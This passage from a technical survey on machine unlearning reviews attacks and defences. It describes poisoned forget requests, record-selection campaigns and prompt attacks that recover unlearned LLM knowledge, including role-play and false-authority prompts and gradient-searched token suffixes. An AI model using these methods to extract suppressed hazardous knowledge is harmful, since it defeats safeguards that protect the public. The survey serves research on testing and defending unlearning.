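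The mathematical version of the account is less convincing. It assumes the word adds random noise centred on zero to the activations, whereas RMU trains the model to push them towards one fixed vector. Huu-Tien and colleagues support the assumption by plotting the changes in the activations along their two main directions of variation, where the changes do centre on zero. But the standard way of finding these directions subtracts the average change first, so the plot may hide a consistent push.

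### Noise as a remedy

The remedy, random noise augmentation, changes the retain term. This term uses the original model's activations or predictions on retain data as its target, and Huu-Tien and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise at one layer of that model. The noise is meant to make the unlearned model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those that a forget-set word causes. On average, the method recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the methods that misdirect activations and 51.7% for the preference methods.

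They also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the disturbance from the word, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the added noise, and $g'$ and $g$ the gradients of the loss with and without the word. Then the probability that the word does no harm at all to the repaired model is about

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\left[\frac{s}{\sigma}\left(1+\frac{\lVert g'\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right].$$

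The paper describes this as a high probability, but the formula never exceeds one half. It gives 35% if the two variances are equal and the gradients are equal. The noise could still reduce the harm on average, but the theorem doesn't measure that, so the case for the remedy depends on the experiments.

The experiments also covered other models. On Llama-3-8B after RMU, the noise raised accuracy on the altered questions from 34.4% to 47.3%, and on college biology questions from 34.7% to 60.4%. The biology questions are perhaps the most realistic test, because they are close to the forget set without any inserted words. But the models forgot slightly less with the noise. WMDP accuracy rose from 31.4% to 34.6% after RMU on Llama-3-8B, and from 27.9% to 33.2% after NPO. The repaired models also relearned the forgotten material faster.

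Most of these tests use a word that a user might type by accident. Huu-Tien and colleagues also selected more harmful phrases from the forget set, those closest in meaning to their source documents. With two-word phrases, the noise raised accuracy after DPO + MSE from 27.4% to 52.0%, but accuracy after RMU stayed at about 52%. The noise helped some unlearning methods and hurt others against four automated methods of building hostile questions. None of the tests altered the forget set itself, so we don't know whether the noise would protect a model against a hostile deletion request.

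### Why the loss cannot separate the words

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, explain the problem with an invented book called "Watermelon on the Moon". Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988". For a sentence of $T$ tokens, gradient ascent minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

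which means that it makes each token less probable given the tokens before it. Ideally, the model would learn to react only to the title. But when the next token is "Watermelon", the model has seen only "The author of". It can lower the probability of "Watermelon" only by reacting to these common words. When the next word is "born", the model has seen both the title and the word "author", and the loss falls just as much whichever of them the model reacts to.

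The reaction also affects the rest of the prompt. If a user asks in one prompt who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, a model that has unlearned the book may fail on both questions, although it still retains the answer to the second. The model can therefore fail on any question containing a common word that has become a signal to forget.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for catastrophic collapse. Collapsed models ignored every token in the prompt, and the paper proposes that this happens because the forget loss penalises relevant and irrelevant tokens alike.

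The retain term offsets some of this damage, but only for words that the retain data contains. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), models keep more of their utility when sentences in the retain set share the structure of those in the forget set. If the retain set includes "Who is the author of" followed by other titles, the retain loss repairs the model's handling of those five words. A general text collection used as the retain set may not contain such matches.

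### Over-represented common words

An attacker with no control over the unlearning algorithm can make this worse by submitting forget data that uses certain common words more often than usual. Ren and colleagues tested this with everyday words such as "please" and "then". The added tokens made up only 2.13% of the text on TOFU and 1.12% on RWKU, a benchmark in which a model must forget real celebrities. The sentences still read naturally and kept all the facts to be forgotten.

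The experiments used LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion. The methods tested on TOFU were gradient difference, NPO and IDK, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". Utility is the share of the correct answer that the model's answer reproduces, averaged over questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. The models answered these questions with and without the common word added. The table shows the results for forgetting 10% of TOFU, averaged over five runs.

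| Model and method | Plain questions, ordinary request | Plain questions, altered request | Questions with the word, ordinary request | Questions with the word, altered request | Same, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
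| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, IDK | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

After the altered request, the model is nearly useless to a user who writes "please", but other users notice little or nothing. Forgetting succeeds about as well as before. An operator who measured forgetting and utility with the standard TOFU questions would therefore approve the model.

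Results varied widely between runs. For gradient difference on LLaMA, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.188, larger than the mean of 0.160. Since the score can't be negative, at least one run must have scored above 0.3. The attack was also weaker with smaller forget requests. When LLaMA forgot 5% of TOFU with NPO, utility on questions with the word fell only from 0.741 to 0.552. Ren and colleagues suspect that the larger request did more harm because it involved more training steps.

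The models also lost less utility on RWKU, between 15% and 51% depending on the model and method. RWKU is closer to real use because the models learned about the celebrities in their original training and the forget set is ordinary prose.

The most extreme result came from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. With gradient difference on LLaMA, the score on general questions containing the common word fell to 0.093, lower than the 0.354 on the forget set, which covers the authors the model was meant to forget.

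### Limiting where forgetting applies

One possible defence is to apply the forget loss only to the words that matter. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) divides forget text into unwanted words and general words and unlearns only the unwanted ones. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) weights each token, on the grounds that a few tokens supply most of the useful gradient and the rest mainly add noise. Ren and colleagues chose not to separate the words because the boundary is often unclear. The "1988" in their example could be a private fact or an ordinary number.

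Their own defence, scope-aware unlearning, leaves the forget data as it is and adds a third term to the objective:

$$\ell_f+\gamma\,\ell_r+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_f\oplus x_r)\big].$$

Here $x_f\oplus x_r$ is a prompt from the forget set followed by one from the retain set, $y$ is the correct answer to the retain prompt, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the term. In the book example, the model is given the question about the author followed by the one about the Eiffel Tower, and is trained to answer the second correctly. It learns that a signal to forget in one part of a prompt doesn't apply to the rest. The operator doesn't need to know which words the attacker chose, because the forget prompts already contain them.

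On LLaMA, the defence restored utility to at least the level seen after an ordinary request. On Mistral, it recovered about a third of the loss with NPO, a little under half with gradient difference and about three quarters with IDK. The defence also raised the forget set score with gradient difference on LLaMA from 0.008 to 0.199, so some of the forgotten answers came back. With NPO on Mistral, it lowered utility on plain questions from 0.584 to 0.438.

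Ren and colleagues compared scope-aware unlearning with two defences against poisoned training data, again for the 10% request and averaged over the three unlearning methods. On LLaMA, utility on questions containing the word was 0.18 with no defence, 0.34 when the operator discarded the forget examples with the highest loss, 0.54 after further training on clean data and 0.67 with scope-aware unlearning. Further training also brought back more of the forgotten answers. On Mistral, none of the three defences raised utility above 0.27.

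The weight $\kappa$ ranged from 2 to 40 across their experiments, and an operator would have to choose it without knowing which words to test. They report results for the defence only on altered requests, so how much it worsens responses to ordinary requests is unknown.

### Why random rewording looks harmless

Wang and colleagues' paraphrases and Ren and colleagues' altered sentences both read naturally and keep the facts to be forgotten. The paraphrases change far more of the wording but barely affected unlearning on WMDP, whereas Ren and colleagues made LLaMA and Mistral nearly unusable for some users by adding about 2% extra tokens. Preserving meaning is therefore not enough to make forget data safe.

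The difference is probably that random changes don't all favor the same word. If 100 sentences each gain a different word, their effects on the model point in largely unrelated directions and add up to about $\sqrt{100}=10$ times the effect of one. If all 100 gain the same word, the total is about 100 times the effect of one. The attacker's shifts in the linear classifier added up in the same way because they all pointed in one direction. The KGW watermark may have done so little harm at ordinary strength because the words it favors keep changing, so no single word gains much over a long text.

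This comparison has two weaknesses. The studies share only one method, NPO, and no benchmark. Ren and colleagues also compare their altered data only with unaltered data. A matched control would add the same number of common words but vary them from sentence to sentence.

The other, more serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues tested their models only on clean questions, on which the models that had unlearned Ren and colleagues' altered data also did well. If a paraphrasing model overused some phrase, and the unlearned model then failed whenever a user typed that phrase, their test would not have shown it. Their results show that random rewording is harmless on average for the questions they asked.

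### Repeated boilerplate

Ordinary data can over-represent common words too. A publisher might request deletion of a thousand articles that all end with the same copyright notice, or a company might want a model to forget customer emails that nearly all begin with "please". Nobody added these words to attack the unlearning process, so they count as natural noise, but they are over-represented in the way an attacker would want.

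Nobody seems to have tested directly whether ordinary words in forget data damage a language model. The closest evidence is in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which used TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. Most of these questions follow one pattern. After unlearning, the researchers trained the model a little further on harmless data to see whether the names would return. Training on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names more readily than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions restored the names within a few updates, while the other facts restored none. This suggests that much of what unlearning suppressed was the pattern of the question.

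When Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning, the model forgot faster and kept more of its utility. We would expect this if some of what a model forgets is repeated wording. Paraphrasing, which Wang and colleagues treated as noise, can therefore improve a forget set. But these experiments varied whole sentence patterns, not the frequency of a common word.

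Kim and colleagues provide indirect support. They padded unlearning requests with facts the model had never learned, and those facts caused most of the increase in retain loss, even though the model had nothing to forget in them. Similarly, a copyright notice contains nothing the publisher wants the model to forget, but the algorithm still computes updates from it.

TOFU is poorly suited to detecting this damage because its retain questions follow the same patterns as its forget questions, so training on them repairs some of it. For a better test, the tester would append one fixed notice to every forget record, use a retain set without the notice, and ask unrelated questions with and without the notice's words. As a control, the tester could append a different notice to each record. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) already provides a benchmark with suitable questions, which share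 sentence structure or names with the forget questions but ask about something else.

### Choosing records or adding text

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, published in April 2026, compares its attack with random changes of the same size, which neither Huang and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues did. It studies reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. The attacker picks a few target questions for the unlearned model to get wrong.

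The paper tests two kinds of unlearning request. In the first, the attacker chooses the genuine training records whose removal does the most harm, and the control is an equal number of random records. In the second, the attacker also appends an optimised string of tokens to each record, and the control appends a random string of the same length to the same records. Two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were first trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then unlearned between 1% and 5% of the training data by gradient ascent. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was wrong and another language model judged the reasoning coherent.

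Both kinds of request did more harm than their controls at every size, and adding text did more harm than choosing records. With 5% of the data unlearned, optimised text succeeded about three times as often as random text. This is good evidence that the attacker's choice of tokens matters, since the two conditions differ in nothing else. The ratio is rough, however, because each test had only 20 target questions.

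A factor of three is also much less than the square root of $D$ expected for images. That rule doesn't apply to text, where the attacker can't make tiny changes and a random string may itself be a large disturbance. The attack also succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer with matching reasons, which is harder to cause than general damage.

An attacker who only wants the model to fail can sometimes succeed just by choosing which records to have removed. In a test on TOFU with Mistral-7B and RMU, removing chosen records destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer the target questions, while removing the same number of random records destroyed about 38% of it. So even an honest request did considerable damage, and an evaluator who left out the random control would have attributed all of the damage to the attacker's choice of records.

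*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, from November 2026, shows that an unlearning request can do targeted harm without any altered text. A model may represent two unrelated people or brands with overlapping patterns of activation, and unlearning one then damages the model's knowledge of the other. An attacker can exploit this by requesting the deletion of names that overlap with a target, without mentioning the target. The attack worked across three areas of knowledge and two families of models, and largely spared unrelated knowledge. An honest user can cause the same harm by accident when asking to remove a name that overlaps with another. The paper's defence estimates the overlap before unlearning and restores most of the damaged knowledge afterwards.

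Hostile forget data can also weaken a model's refusals, as Song, Kim and colleagues found in *Refusal Is Not an Option*. It can leave forgetting incomplete in a hidden way too, although Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Forgetting to Forget* for an adversary who controls the whole training process, not only the data.

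## Telling a noisy deletion request from a hostile one

Attacks that alter forget data work only if the operator accepts the altered copy. The operator could defend against them by comparing each request with the training data before unlearning, although honest users often hold imperfect copies too, such as a photograph that a messaging app has compressed. Jasiorski and colleagues mention hash-checking as a way to block data that was never in the training set. But an ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so this check would also reject the compressed photograph.

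The operator therefore needs some tolerance, and a distance threshold seems the natural way to provide it. The operator accepts an image within a distance $\tau$ of some stored original and rejects it otherwise. This works if noise in honest requests changes images only slightly and attackers change them a lot.

### Checking requests by distance

Huang and colleagues tested this idea on 100 CIFAR images. To simulate honest requests, they saved each image as a JPEG at several quality settings. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and some loss can occur even at the highest setting. They produced the hostile images with the same kind of search that had made their models collapse. One version of the search could change the pixels freely, while the other pulled the images back to within a fixed total pixel distance of the originals after every step.

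They tried six measures of distance. Four are image hashes, short fingerprints that an operator can keep when storing every training image would take too much space. The average hash, for example, shrinks an image to a small grey grid and records which cells are brighter than the mean, so similar images get similar hashes. The fifth measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in a trained image network. The sixth is pixel distance, which requires the original images.

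The results use AUROC, the same score as the AUC in PrivLeak, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. If $d$ is an image's distance from its original, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(d_{\text{hostile}}>d_{\text{honest}})+\tfrac12\Pr(d_{\text{hostile}}=d_{\text{honest}})$$

for a hostile and an honest image drawn at random. A score of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is again chance.

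When the attacker could change the pixels freely, most measures had an AUROC above 0.7, which Huang and colleagues call fairly effective. An operator might disagree, because at an AUROC of 0.7, a threshold that accepts 95% of honest images also accepts about 82% of hostile ones, if both sets of distances follow bell curves of equal width.

When the attacker kept the changes small, the scores often fell well below 0.5, so the hostile images were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS, which had been highly effective against unrestricted changes, was now the weakest measure. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary JPEG copies would let most of these attacks through. Reversing the rule to reject images that are too close wouldn't help, because it would also reject perfect copies, and the attacker could make slightly larger changes to get past it.

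The square-root rule may explain why a perturbation's size is a poor guide to whether a deletion request is hostile. For 100 CIFAR images the factor is about 554, so an attack can be much shorter than the noise in an honest copy and still do more damage. The rule is only approximate here, since JPEG noise isn't random in direction.

JPEG compression is also a mild test of tolerance. A user might submit a screenshot or a cropped copy, and shifting a detailed picture by just one pixel can produce a large pixel distance, although nobody would notice the difference. An operator who wants to accept such copies needs an even looser threshold than JPEG compression requires.

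A threshold is still useful because it limits the attacker's perturbation budget. The operator then needs to know the worst-case harm $W$ when $\varepsilon$ equals the threshold. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the limited attack, so we don't know how strict a threshold would have to be to make the attack harmless.

Similarity filters for text involve a comparable trade-off, although they are usually used to remove repetition. According to *FIT to Forget* (2026), overlapping requests push the model in the same direction and suppress common words. Operators can discard text that closely resembles earlier requests, but a strict filter drops content that the model should forget, while a loose one lets the harmful overlap through. The paper adds a second check, which keeps a similar passage if it still contributes to the model's predictions. The method addresses redundancy but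 wasn't designed to recognise an attacker.

### Looking up the stored original

An operator who still has all the training images doesn't need to decide whether a submitted copy is noisy or hostile. Huang and colleagues propose using the copy only to search for the closest stored image, which the system then unlearns. The attacker's pixels therefore never reach the unlearning algorithm. The same step removes natural noise, because searching with a compressed photograph returns the clean original.

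This search requires the operator to keep a full copy of the training data, which is one of the burdens approximate unlearning was meant to avoid. It will also return a closest match for an image that was never in the training set, so the operator still needs a threshold to recognise when there is no real match. Finding the correct record doesn't establish that the requester has any right to delete it.

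Retrieval also leaves the attacker free to choose which genuine records to submit. With gradient ascent, that choice alone can raise the retain error for ten images from 3.8% to 30.9%. Huang and colleagues looked for the worst selection by random sampling, so a directed search might find a worse one.

They also tested 500 random selections per size under exact unlearning, where the choice of records mattered much less. The effect grew slightly with larger forget sets, because retraining then had less data. Similarly, Jasiorski and colleagues found that removing the 25 digit images that ruined the influence-function method barely affected retraining, and the retrained model still reached 98.7% accuracy. For small requests, most of the damage therefore seems to come from the approximate algorithm rather than the loss of the records.

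### Large campaigns against a retrained model

Sampling a few hundred selections can badly underestimate what a determined group could do. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. They ranked images by an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much an image adds to accuracy on average when added to different subsets of the data.

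Test accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions and 81.6% after deleting the images that one initial ranking rated most valuable. It fell to 62.7% when the requester recalculated the ranking after every batch. All three campaigns removed the same number of images, so the last one's additional loss of about 20 points came entirely from which images it removed.

Collecting requests and processing them all at once would not prevent this if the attacker knows the whole training set. After full retraining, the model depends only on which records remain. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that a requester with that knowledge gains nothing in principle from seeing the intermediate models, because the requester could simulate them. The attacker could therefore work out the 9,000 images in advance and submit them together.

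Requesters who know the training data have an advantage over those who know only their own records. Cianfarani and Cohen illustrate this with a model that memorises the label of each group of identical records and guesses only once every record in a group is gone. Suppose there are two equally common groups, whose sizes in the training set vary by chance, and the requesters may delete half the expected total number of records. The probability that at least one group is small enough to delete entirely is about 3/4. Requesters who pool their information can find such a group, whereas someone who picks blindly succeeds only half the time. Success raises the error by 25 percentage points, so the expected increase is about 18.8 points with pooling and 12.5 without.

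These campaigns are far larger than the requests in Huang and colleagues' attacks. Deleting 36% of the training data would take requests from many people, or from one party with rights over much of it. The effect also depends on the algorithm. SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere, caused little or no loss of accuracy. SCRUB may really be more resistant, but the experiment measured only test accuracy, and an algorithm that forgets less would also be harder to damage this way.

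Hostile deletion requests can threaten privacy as well as accuracy. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by issuing deletion requests. The attack works because perfect retraining reveals how the output changes when a record is removed. A filter for altered data can't stop it because every request is genuine.

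### Searching for records that resist forgetting

An attacker may instead want the unlearning to fail. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, were the first to search systematically for the genuine records that are hardest to forget. Their search has two levels. Each training image $z_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the image is in the forget set and 0 if not. The lower level produces an unlearned model for a given selection, and the upper level looks for the selection that this model still predicts best:

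$$\min_w\;\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w);z_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

$$\theta_u(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\big[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)-w_i\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, and the term with $\lambda$ stabilizes the search. The number of selected images is fixed, but the weights can be anywhere between 0 and 1 until the end of the search.

Calculating how the unlearned model changes with the weights would take the most computation. Fan and colleagues avoid this by training the lower level with only the sign of each gradient. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the model with respect to the weights is zero. The search can then alternate between unlearning the current selection and shifting weight towards the images with the lowest remaining loss, for about 20 rounds. The shortcut ignores part of the problem, so the result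 may not be the true worst case.

A model retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-10 misclassified 5.3% of the removed images, about the same as its error on new images. A model retrained without the worst-case 10% classified all the removed images correctly, and its test accuracy was slightly higher, at 94.7% compared with 94.4%. The worst-case images were largely redundant because similar ones remained in the training set. In a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, for example, the search picked many blonde women, a common and easily learned combination.

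Fan and colleagues then compared nine approximate methods with retraining. The table gives the average gap over four scores: error on the forget set, the share of that set that a membership test classifies as unused in training, accuracy on retained images, and accuracy on new images.

| Method | Gives forget images false labels | Gap, random set | Gap, worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 2.00 | 1.37 |
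| Retraining the last layers (EU-k) | No | 4.04 | 3.28 |
| Fine-tuning the last layers (CF-k) | No | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | No | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning towards sparse weights | No | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| Random labels | Yes | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| Boundary expanding | Yes | 4.28 | 34.70 |
| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 6.84 | 37.22 |
| SalUn | Yes | 1.89 | 24.51 |

SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, came closest to retraining on random sets but was about 25 points away on the worst-case set. Nearly all of that gap comes from the membership test, which classified 96% of the forget images as unused after SalUn but none after retraining. The false labels made the model respond to these images as if they were unlike its training data, whereas a model that had never seen them would have responded as if it had been trained on them. With the two boundary methods,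 test accuracy was also about 15 or 16 points lower after unlearning the worst-case set than after unlearning random sets, so unlearning a set chosen to be hard to forget can also damage the model.

The good results in the table need more caution. The original model also classifies these images correctly, so a method that did nothing would match retraining almost perfectly. CF-k comes close to doing nothing. On random sets, its error on the forget images was 0.02%, compared with 5.3% after retraining. A worst-case set of this kind is useful for exposing methods that change too much, but it doesn't show whether a method forgets enough.

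Later work built on the idea that some records are harder to forget than others. *MUBox* (2025) ran its own worst-case test and concluded that no method unlearned effectively, although there too the retrained model recognised more of the forget set than usual. *LoReUn* (2025) found that images with a low loss under the original model were harder to forget, and used the loss to reweight them during unlearning.

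*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites evidence that examples are harder to unlearn the more the model has memorised them. This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, whose hard examples are ordinary ones, but the two papers probably use "hard" in different senses. A model still recognises a redundant image however much it is retrained, whereas it has to change a lot before it behaves like a model retrained without a memorised image. A tester should include both kinds of image.

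*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) objects that worst-case selection gives only a yes or no for each example and doesn't explain why an example resists forgetting. It proposes a continuous score based on the model's internal mechanisms. The objection about yes-or-no answers is a little unfair, since Fan and colleagues' weights also rank the examples before the final selection.

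Even a random choice of forget set can change which method looks best. *OFMU* (2025) repeated a TOFU test on five random forget sets and found that the ranking of methods could flip, notably for NPO and gradient difference. NPO had an average forget quality of 0.38 (standard deviation 0.05), and gradient difference had 0.33 (standard deviation 0.06). Each set had only one run, so some of this variation may come from training rather than the choice of forget set.

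### Letting the user supply only a name

Retrieval works when the operator has the training data and can identify the records. Both conditions may fail for a person whose details are scattered across a language model's training text. In several recent designs, the user therefore names what the model should forget, and the operator uses the model itself to build the forget set.

*From Anchors to Supervision*, published in April 2026, describes one such system, MAGE. It asks the model about the named person ten times and keeps the people, works, dates and other details that recur in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. It then asks how each detail relates to the person, which brings up further details. Finally, it turns the connections into short questions and answers for the unlearning algorithm. A separate set of questions about related people helps protect knowledge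 the model should keep.

When a deletion request gives a name instead of documents, the user no longer has to send private text to the operator, and an attacker can't add extra common words. A name is also easier to audit than a thousand documents.

MAGE worked well on questions about real celebrities from the RWKU benchmark. Gradient ascent on MAGE's forget set reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones from 0.68 to 0.54, compared with 0.60 for a forget set drawn from the benchmark's own Wikipedia-based material. Scores on related people were almost equal for the two forget sets, at about 0.64.

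The results were weaker for the original wording. RWKU also measures the model's loss on real passages about each person, which should rise if the passages become less familiar. The Wikipedia-based material raised this loss from 1.91 to 3.11, but MAGE raised it only to 1.99, barely more than it rose on unrelated passages. This matches the earlier finding that paraphrased novels did little to hide the originals from a membership test. A name-only request may therefore work better for someone who wants a model to stop answering questions than for an author who wants it to forget a text.

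On TOFU, the same measure of answer overlap fell from 0.95 to 0.45 with MAGE and to 0.07 with the benchmark's own forget set, though the forget set also reduced the model's utility more. For one fictional author, MAGE found the birthplace, an award and several books, but it listed a wrong birth year alongside the right one. It also missed the parents' occupations, the sort of detail a real person might most want the model to forget.

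Building the forget set also takes many queries. MAGE needed an average of 88 rounds for each RWKU celebrity, with up to ten queries per round. It needed about 14 rounds for each fictitious author in TOFU, because the model had learned less about them. The operator has to repeat the process for each model, since different models output different information about the same person.

Kim and colleagues developed a similar system, CONFS, to avoid requests that omit information a model has learned or include information it never learned. CONFS prompts the model for information about a person and breaks the answers into single facts, such as one linking a person to a university by the relation "studied at". It then prompts the model again for missing details and discards facts that the model doesn't repeat consistently. A false statement that the model always repeats stays in the forget set. That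 is reasonable for privacy, since a consistent falsehood about someone can also do harm, but it means the forget set is not evidence of what the training data contained.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* takes an intermediate approach for language models, describing the target through a set of prompts and optionally adding a small sample of retained text for repair. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* used an earlier form of the same idea, synthetic textbook chapters, mainly to save experts the work of compiling a forget set.

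All these designs replace the user's errors with the model's omissions and fabrications. The requester still chooses the target, so the operator has to check who is making the request and what else the model would unlearn.

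## Perturbing the questions or the weights after unlearning

Most papers on "robust unlearning" never alter the forget set. They unlearn from clean data, then change the questions or train the finished model further, and check whether the knowledge comes back. Loosely, every robustness test measures some score

$$S\big(U(z+\delta)+\omega,\;q+\eta\big),$$

where $U$ is the unlearning algorithm, $z$ the forget data and $q$ a question, and $\delta$, $\omega$ and $\eta$ are changes to the data, the weights and the question. A test with $\delta=0$ neither supports nor refutes a claim about noisy forget data.

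As with forget data, changes to the questions or the weights can be natural or adversarial.

### Rephrased, related and translated questions

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning carries over to questions near the forgotten ones. Some questions are rephrased, some reverse the relation (asking for the father instead of the son), some use another name for the subject, and some need one more step. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to give the son's birthday. The benchmark covers 13 unlearning methods and includes a control that many studies lack, a model that never trained on the forget set.

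Each score below is the percentage of the correct answer that the model reproduced. The TOFU results are for a 7-billion-parameter model made to forget 5% of the authors. The other results are for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and use ZsRE, a set of short factual questions.

| Questions | Never-trained model | After GA | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, original wording | 39.6 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
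| TOFU, rephrased | 35.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| ZsRE, relation reversed | 50.4 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| ZsRE, subject renamed | 50.4 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| ZsRE, one more step | 49.1 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Wang, Jing and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to generalise to rephrased questions. On TOFU, the problem was instead that the models had not forgotten much even under the original wording. Rephrasing lowered their scores, and after GA it cut the lead over the never-trained model from about 34 points to 10.

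An average can still hide individual leaks. One unlearned model gave the wrong genre for a fictional author when asked the original question, but the right genre when the question was reworded. This matters little for a user who asks once, but someone who tries twenty phrasings has twenty chances to get the right answer.

The results on questions that need another step are more worrying, since the models stay about 50 points above the control. But 99% is surprisingly high for such a small model if it has to work out the answers. It may have memorised them separately during fine-tuning. The result would then show that unlearning one fact leaves a related fact in place, not that the model can still reason from the forgotten one.

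Translating the questions seems to recover very little. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, translated 40 TOFU questions into seven languages and put them to four unlearned models. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. This rate may be too low, because the test counts words shared with a reference answer. If a model replied in Arabic and the reference was in English, even a correct reply would score close to zero. The leak rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, a pattern this flaw would produce.

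### Prompts that someone has searched for

Gupta and colleagues also attacked the same four models in English. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play, false claims of authority and multiple choice, and reworked the ones that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. The forget set was the smallest TOFU split, with two authors. (AltPO, one of the methods tested, resembles NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.)

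| Method | Forget quality | Success, all styles (%) | Success, direct questions (%) | Success, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |

The rate for the "unprotected base model", presumably the model before unlearning, was 87.5%. Unlearning therefore appears to have given almost no protection against an attacker, even though three methods had a forget quality above 0.9.

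The prompts in the direct-question column do little more than ask the question and request a factual answer, yet they succeeded about as often as the role-play prompts. This suggests a less dramatic reading. Either the models had forgotten little in the first place, which a statistical test on 40 questions could easily miss, or the judge counted too many replies as leaks.

There is evidence for both. In one reply, a model named the French literary prize that a fictional author had won, which is hard to guess. In another, a model invented jobs for both of the author's parents, yet the reply scored 0.739, probably because it repeated the wording of the reference answer. When a human checked ten replies, the judge was right on seven, and two of its three errors were wrong answers counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues point out that the judge's scores correlate at 0.924 with a measure of shared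 wording, but that measure rewards the same repetition, so the correlation doesn't rule out the problem.

In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues present the Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which searches more directly. It appends a string of tokens to the question, uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, and keeps the one that makes the forgotten answer most probable. The same string has to work for many questions. They tested the attack on ten models, each of which had unlearned a different subject with NPO.

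The paper's headline result is that the attack recovers unlearned knowledge in 55.2% of the questions. This appears to be the total score under attack, not the gain from it. In the paper's main tests, the same model scored 76.9 before unlearning and 40.3 after NPO with no attack, and the largest gain reported for the attack is 15.25 points. That gain is roughly two fifths of what NPO had suppressed.

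The attacker doesn't need the unlearned model, because strings optimised on the original model worked nearly as well. An operator who has already published the original weights therefore gains little by hiding the unlearned ones. The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know the test questions or had to optimise the string on other subjects.

Yuan and colleagues also propose a defence that builds the worst case into unlearning:

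$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\min_{\lVert a\rVert\le\kappa}\ell(\theta;x,y,a)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $a$ is a vector added to the model's activations at one layer. The inner step finds the vector that best restores the forgotten answer, and the outer step trains the model to fail even with that vector present. Combined with NPO, this lowered the score on forgotten knowledge from 40.3 to 15.5, but also on neighbouring knowledge from 75.1 to 63.3. Attacks then raised the forgotten-knowledge score about half as much as before. Some of the benefit may not require searching for the best vector, because a random one also improved forgetting over plain NPO.

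### When the prompt can carry the answer

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why testing unlearning with the strongest available attack fails, even if stronger attacks reveal more.

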